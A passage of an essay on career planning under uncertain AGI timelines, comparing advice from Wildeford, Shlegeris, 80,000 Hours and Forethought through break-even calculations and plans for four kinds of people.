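Both authors' estimates are highest for the 2035 case, about 30% and 55% above the 2027 case. So a person who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well have that much more effect in the 2027 case. The student, who would have just begun either plan in 2027, almost certainly wouldn't.

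Forethought gives the first author's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four chances multiply to 0.16. On that author's estimates, the 2035 case is therefore about 75% better than the 2045 case, rather than the 93% stated in the note. The correction doesn't change the order, and the estimates are too rough for it to matter much. The authors' estimates of the chance that people in power will have good enough values differ by a factor of more than three. They describe several of their numbers as "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked the short timeline first on a different day. The 2045 case scores badly partly because they think China is more likely to lead by then, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does. Both judgements are uncertain.

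Forethought's estimates mean that the student's choice of plan depends partly on the subject they choose. If leverage is twice as high in the illustration's 2030 and 2035 cases, to represent work against a takeover, training has to multiply yearly impact by 2.4 if influence ends at AGI. If leverage is instead twice as high in the 2047 case, to represent work on AI rights or the concentration of power, training has to multiply it by 1.75. The doubling is only for illustration and is larger than any difference in Forethought's table. Forethought also couldn't tell whether longer timelines would give people more or fewer opportunities to improve the future. People would understand the problems better, but would probably have less influence over the projects that built the AI.

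### Which inputs are guesses

The date of AGI is uncertain, but forecasters have published probabilities that others can score later. People can also measure the size of the AI safety field. But they can only guess how fast an extra year's work loses value, because nobody has measured how much of the field's growth comes from the efforts of people already in it.

There is even less evidence for the years after AGI. The twelve years and the weight of a quarter are assumptions for the illustration, and Todd's 10 to 15 years is a remark about what could happen in a slow takeoff. These numbers also don't account for whether the student's career capital would still be useful after AGI. If a doctorate helps much less once AI can do the same research, its multiplier is lower after AGI than before. In the illustration with twelve full years, a doctorate that doubled the student's impact until AGI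 and added nothing afterwards would give 2 × 5.0 + 11.1 = 21.1 years' worth of work, compared with 22.1 for starting now. If the multiplier lasted after AGI, about 1.37 would be enough to match starting now.

In the illustration, the premium on early work changes the required multiplier more than the years after AGI do. Giving full weight to twelve further years lowers the multiplier from 2.02 to 1.37, while a yearly premium of 20% raises it to 5.4. A student who is confident that influence will continue after AGI could therefore still be right to take the job, if early policy work is valuable enough.

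The student's own multiplier may be the easiest input to improve. They could ask people who hire for the jobs they want how someone with a new doctorate compares with someone who has spent six years in the department, and how often each gets a chance to change a decision. The answers would describe the world before AGI, but they would be better evidence than a general estimate of a PhD's value.

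## How far ahead people at different career stages should plan

Career advice for people who expect AGI ranges from reviewing plans every few months to building a career of more than 40 years. Much of the difference comes from the advisers' assumptions about AI, but they were also writing for different readers.

### The advice and its premises

Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, argued for one of the shortest planning horizons in an August 2026 post on policy careers. He thinks AI will probably be able to do all of AI research in about four years, and gives roughly a 10% chance that it could within one. He says a person in an ordinary career might achieve two units of impact a year for more than 30 years, so spending a few years on study at the start takes away little of the total. As superintelligence approaches, he expects most of a career's impact to come from a handful of openings,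 at times nobody can predict. He compares this to March 2020, when governments suddenly needed pandemic policies and some of the most important people were those who were well placed and quick to react. On these assumptions, he says, a six-year PhD "seems insane". He advises people to do useful policy work now, keep the contacts and freedom to move when an opening comes, and rethink their plans every few months.

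If nobody can predict the openings, people should get ready early and stay ready. If each year brings a 20% chance of an opening that suits a particular person, someone in position for four years has a 59% chance of getting at least one, and someone in position for ten years has an 89% chance. The pandemic example also gives some support to slow preparation. Wildeford notes that some of the people who mattered in March 2020 had spent years writing plans that suddenly became important.

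His advice to concentrate on the next one to four years therefore depends mostly on a separate claim, that the world after superintelligence will be too different to plan a career around. But in one of the futures he lists, people still have a lot to do. Not knowing whether that future will happen is a good reason to give it less weight, and a very good reason not to train for one particular job in 2040, but it doesn't justify ignoring that future.

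In 2023, Buck Shlegeris chose to plan seven years ahead. He allowed four years, until 2027, before AI had advanced enough to change what he should be doing, and three more, until 2030, before it had made the world unrecognisable. His median estimate for the first period was longer than four years, but he expected the second to last about three.

In late 2026, Shlegeris's timetable looks reasonable, and perhaps a little slow. He expected his work to change once AI companies believed they were building models that would soon transform the world and could take it over. Some companies may already believe this. According to 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, Jack Clark of Anthropic argues there is a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. METR also reported the faster pace of development at Anthropic when about one of Shlegeris's four years remained.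 For anyone copying his plan now, it makes more sense to keep his dates, 2027 and 2030, than to start another seven years from today.

80,000 Hours shortened its own planning horizon in 2025, when it decided to focus its new work on helping AGI go well. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible and saw a chance to influence it before laws and norms were in place. It suggested that readers check whether their plans matched their own forecasts and consider work that would have results sooner. It did not think everyone should work on AI, and said new information about AI's likely path could change its view.

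People who choose work with earlier results can still plan for the years after AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* plans for the period of 4 to 15 years described earlier, but also recommends being ready for a world in which AGI doesn't arrive and good opportunities remain after 2040. It considers a year spent becoming 30% more productive probably worthwhile. As in Todd's 20% example, that year slightly reduces the total work done over the shortest horizon, but over 15 years it raises the total to 18.2 years' worth.

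People who argue for much longer plans point to retirement ages. Many young people in Britain will not receive a state pension until they are at least 68. Someone who starts work at 24 and stops at 68 has 44 years of work, or about 88,000 hours, so they have time to try several fields and recover from a bad start. Someone who retrains at 50 could still have 15 years to use the new skills. One defender of this view left a first PhD after a few months, worked in hospitality for almost a year, and was about to start a policy job at 30, near the end of a second PhD.

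A first-year economics PhD student argued that if AGI is ten years away, a doctorate could take up half the remaining time. One reply to an earlier version of this worry was that if AI replaces today's jobs, nobody knows which new ones to train for, so broad skills still make sense. That is a fair reason to prefer broad training to narrow, but it doesn't show that there will be time to benefit from either.

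### Where the advice conflicts

The gap between a 44-year career and a seven-year plan comes mostly from disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Timing matters much less to the gap between Wildeford and 80,000 Hours, who both think AGI could come by about 2030. They differ over the years after AGI, which Wildeford doubts anyone can plan for.

Takeoff speed gets less attention than it should. Shlegeris's three years imply a fairly fast change, and Wildeford says only that well-informed people disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. If superintelligence took another 13 years, someone who followed Wildeford's advice until 2030 could still have most of the important opportunities ahead of them. They would have good contacts and experience, but might regret putting off all longer training.

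How far ahead to plan also depends on whether the plan covers when a person works or when the work has results. An animal advocate suggested to Shlegeris that his timetable might mean doing as much good for animals as possible within about seven years, since campaigns that take 15 to 20 years could achieve nothing. But another reader recommended that advocates work now on what happens after those seven years, because if AGI makes it possible to settle other planets, it will matter a great deal whether the settlers bring factory farms.

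A person can plan past AGI without expecting to have a job after it. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* recommends starting an independent organisation to test the character of AI systems, including when they refuse requests, and to hold developers to their own published standards. Someone could found this organisation in 2028, lose the job to AI in 2033, and still have influenced how AI systems behave in 2040. The work can matter even if the founder's skills lose their value, as long as it produces results while people can still change how AI systems behave.

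### A break-even calculation

A first-year university student used invented numbers to compare entering AI safety research as fast as possible with staying at university to build deeper skills. If AGI comes soon, the fast plan would have 5 units of impact and the slow plan none. If AGI takes longer, the fast plan would have 2 and the slow plan 50.

If both cases are equally likely, the slow plan wins by 25 to 3.5. With a probability p that AGI comes soon, the plans are equally good when

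5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p)

This gives p = 48/53, or about 91%, as the student says. At 80% the slow plan still wins, by 10 to 4.4.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends almost entirely on the figure of 50 for the slow plan's success, which makes it 25 times as good as the fast plan whenever there is enough time. The next table uses lower figures and shows how confident a person would have to be in early AGI for the fast plan to be better. The last column assumes that the slow plan also achieves 3 units after an early AGI, because some decisions are still open.

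| Slow plan's impact if AGI takes longer | Break-even if it achieves nothing after early AGI | Break-even if it achieves 3 after early AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 96% |
| 20 | 78% | 90% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% |
| 5 | 38% | 60% |

The student adds that being 91% confident about anything so uncertain should worry people. That's true, but if the slow plan is only five times as good as the fast one, the confidence needed falls to 62%, almost the same as the 63% chance Kokotajlo gave in March of AI matching top experts before 2033.

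The fast plan also achieves less when there is more time, which is odd. The student argues that a person who rushes will use up their resources without deep foundations. But people learn at work, and someone who enters the field in 2027 could still train in 2030. If the fast plan achieved 10 in the longer case and the slow plan 20, the threshold would be 67%.

### Four people, two takeoffs

The table gives plans for four people, again assuming AGI in 2032 and superintelligence in 2034 if takeoff is fast or 2045 if it is slow. Keeping the AGI date fixed shows what takeoff speed alone changes, but a fast takeoff would probably come with earlier AGI, which would make quick results more important.

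| Person | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | A plan that does tolerably in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student, graduating in 2030 | Look for useful work now and leave early for a good job | Finish a broad degree, then train for a question likely to stay open | Finish the degree and complete one real project a year |
| Someone offered a six-year doctorate | Take the policy job | Take the doctorate if the supervisor is excellent | Take the job and defer the offer, or find a shorter doctorate |
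| Mid-level official | Move to an AI post and prepare powers that work within days | Rise to a senior post and keep independent experts | Move to an AI post without leaving government |
| Established AI safety researcher | Work on methods that companies can use at once | Build a research group and include slower theoretical work | Work mostly on usable methods, with a fixed share for slower research |

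The first-year student has the least to lose by waiting, because they can't yet do much. 80,000 Hours says people under 24 should usually concentrate on career capital, and that most people at the start of a career need one to three years to build useful skills. It says finishing college can be a worthwhile detour. The student will have 15 years between graduation and superintelligence if takeoff is slow and four if it is fast, which is still enough time to progress beyond a junior job.

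A student can prepare for a fast takeoff with little extra work by doing one project a year, such as a short study of an AI law or a test of a model. Employers could judge the project before the student finished a degree, and it would help the student find out what they are good at. If it led to a job offer in 2028, the student could take a year's leave to try the job.

Fear of automation is a weak reason for this student to give up university for manual work. In 80,000 Hours' summary, Todd argues that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because the gap in pay is still large and might take a long time to close. He suggests office work that depends on social skills, management or messy problems instead. Someone already undecided between college and a trade has a stronger reason to choose the trade than a few years ago.

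For the person with a PhD offer, a good supervisor could matter more than the qualification. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* points out that testing a research idea can easily take six months, while an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A mentor's opinion is less reliable than an experiment, but over six years a person working alone might get 12 results to learn from, whereas one who proposed an idea to a mentor every week would get about 300 judgements.

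*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* replies that AI safety employers care whether people can do good work, not whether they have a degree. It says the leaders of the Google and Anthropic teams that study the inner workings of AI models don't have graduate degrees. It also stresses finding a good mentor, so someone who could get the same guidance in a job would have little reason to choose a PhD.

A PhD can take from three to seven years, depending on the country. If influence ends at AGI, shortening the doctorate from six years to three lowers the required multiplier in the earlier illustration from 2.02 to 1.42. That helps almost as much as twelve full years of influence after AGI would, and the student can arrange it without knowing anything about takeoff.

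If takeoff is slow, deferring the offer for a year does little harm, because the doctorate would end in 2034 instead of 2033, leaving 11 years before superintelligence instead of 12. The student would spend the year doing useful work and find out whether the acceleration at Anthropic had lasted. If the university refuses to defer the offer, the job is the safer choice unless the supervisor is exceptional.

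The mid-level official should plan further ahead than Wildeford recommends, because their authority could matter most after AGI. Leicht argues in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that the greatest danger comes after AI can do human-level work on a large scale but before it is superhuman at planning, research and invention. If AGI arrives in 2032, that period ends in 2034 or 2045. An official who had left government by 2031 would miss all of it.

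The official doesn't need a degree in AI to prepare. Wildeford says some questions in AI policy are so new and narrow that a focused person could read nearly everything about them in a few months. He has seen many people go from knowing very little to being top experts on such a question within a year. He noticed these people because they succeeded, so the examples don't show how often people who try this succeed. But an official with ten years' experience already has the part of the preparation that takes longest.

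If takeoff is fast, the official's most valuable work might be a change that looks minor today, such as cutting the notice period for suspending an AI system from 30 days to two. They could draft the rule now and propose it when it has a better chance of passing, since Wildeford thinks a proposal that people ignored in March 2026 might have succeeded by August. Rules that require transparency or protect whistleblowers would be useful at almost any takeoff speed. If takeoff is slow, the official has time to get promoted, and should use some of that time to recruit junior staff who can check what AI systems recommend. A secondment to an AI regulator would help in both cases, and the official would keep their seniority.

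Established researchers gain less from further training. Todd told 80,000 Hours that they can focus much more on the shortest scenarios. Shlegeris thought that once powerful AI was close, researchers shouldn't count on having time to develop fundamentally new safety methods, except perhaps if AI did most of the work. They would mainly apply methods that already looked usable. He expected to work more closely with AI companies and to study dangerous behaviour in their real models instead of building artificial examples of it.

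Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, would keep more slow research going. Reed reports that Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but Irving still wants a much broader range of theoretical and experimental work. He thinks companies' alignment plans might succeed, but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman. He also wants to slow AI development now, which would give a broad research programme more time and make it much more likely to finish.

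If every researcher prepared only for a fast takeoff, nobody would be ready to make use of a slowdown. Researchers can avoid this by reserving a fixed share of their time for slower work, without committing a whole career to it. In 2023 Shlegeris planned to put about 70% of his effort into his current research, 20% into learning things with no immediate benefit, and a little into preparing for the period after 2027. A researcher in late 2026 should probably put far more into that preparation.

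Shlegeris also asked himself how much of his career's value would be lost if he died just before powerful AI became imminent. He had assumed that most of his impact would come before then, but after a few weeks' thought he was less sure. A researcher who thinks most of their impact will come after that point should find out now which company or institute would take them, and practise directing AI systems on a problem they know well.

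### Keeping options open

A doctorate on AI rights prepares someone for particular work in particular years. Savings, good health, a good reputation and commitments that are easy to leave are useful in many more futures, including one in which AGI doesn't arrive until 2050. People who think nobody can plan for the world after superintelligence still have good reason to want these things.

Wildeford gave this kind of advice to a teenager of 14 or 15 who planned to live in a camper van and donate everything. He told them to explore and avoid binding commitments, because nobody can know at that age what they will be best at. He suggested they could give away 20% of their income without giving up everything else.

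Savings are probably most useful before AGI, but they take time to build. A person who saves a fifth of their take-home pay needs four years to save one year's expenses, so someone who starts in 2027 would finish in 2031. Someone who saves a third would need two years.

Health matters most to people who think they have very little time. Shlegeris felt exhausted and rushed for much of the year before he wrote his plan, and guessed that this had made him less productive overall. He decided to work at the pace of a first-year undergraduate, for whom each month is about 2% of the degree. Someone who works 10% harder for four years gains about five months of work, but loses more than that if they then need six months to recover.

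A job can help someone gain some contacts but lose others. 80,000 Hours calls working at a leading AI company a difficult question, because some people who worry about AI think nobody should do it, while others want cautious people inside even the most reckless companies. A researcher who joins one might later find it harder to persuade a government that they are independent. They could still take the job, but they should weigh that drawback before accepting.

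Some large career changes are easier to undo than they look. 80,000 Hours thinks that five years spent learning about AI most likely wouldn't set a person back, because they could probably return to their previous path. Returning will be harder in jobs where people lose clients or a licence if they leave.

Too much flexibility can also hurt a career, because a person who avoids every commitment may never become good enough at anything for others to need them. 80,000 Hours would rather people did excellent work in an unrelated field for two years than mediocre work in a relevant one for four. The official's secondment and the first-year student's leave of absence are useful because they let each person commit seriously to something and still go back.

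### What should change a plan

Wildeford recommends taking things a few months at a time, while 80,000 Hours suggests reviewing a good job after one or two years. Long projects would suffer if people reconsidered them after every new AI model. People could instead fully review their plans once a year and decide in advance which events would justify an earlier review.

The best reason to shorten a plan would be AI research continuing to accelerate. METR's result covers only one company over a short period. If outside evaluators found that the pace of research doubled again in 2027, at several companies and with little growth in chips or staff, the person with the deferred doctorate should give up the offer. If the pace fell back to normal by the end of 2027, the doctorate would look better than it does now.

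How far ahead to plan also depends on which tasks AI gets better at. According to Reed, Irving is most uncertain about whether AI will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgement, intuition and long-term planning. If AI systems began to run year-long projects well with little supervision, superintelligence would probably be closer and human judgement would lose value sooner. If they kept failing at such projects, that would be a reason to plan further ahead, even if AI kept setting records in mathematics and programming.

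80,000 Hours expects the growth of computing power and research staff to run into limits around 2028 to 2032. To a first approximation, it thinks AI will either reach AGI before then or improve much more slowly afterwards. If by 2031 companies have stopped increasing their spending on chips and AI still can't do AI research, the first-year student, who would be about 23, could reasonably begin a long doctorate.

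A binding slowdown would also be a reason to lengthen plans, once there is good evidence that it binds, such as inspectors inside data centres. A joint statement by two presidents would be very little evidence. The rest of the world would also keep changing during a slowdown in AI. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that even if AI stayed at today's level, over the next 20 years it would change the world as much as the internet did. In the Plan A scenario, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

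People would therefore have longer to influence the outcome, but many of their skills might become obsolete just as soon. The official would gain the most from such an agreement, because governments would need people to enforce it for years. Someone with a new doctorate would gain much less if they had no post when the agreement began.

Changes in a person's own field could matter as much as news about AI. If a government department announced that it would stop hiring junior staff in 2029, anyone who wanted a junior job there would need to apply before then, however fast they expected takeoff to be. If parliament passed a lasting law on AI rights in 2030, much of the chance to influence AI rights would be gone two years before AGI. If officials in a department were approving AI recommendations without reading them in 2035, a career there would have few useful years left, even with superintelligence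 ten years away.
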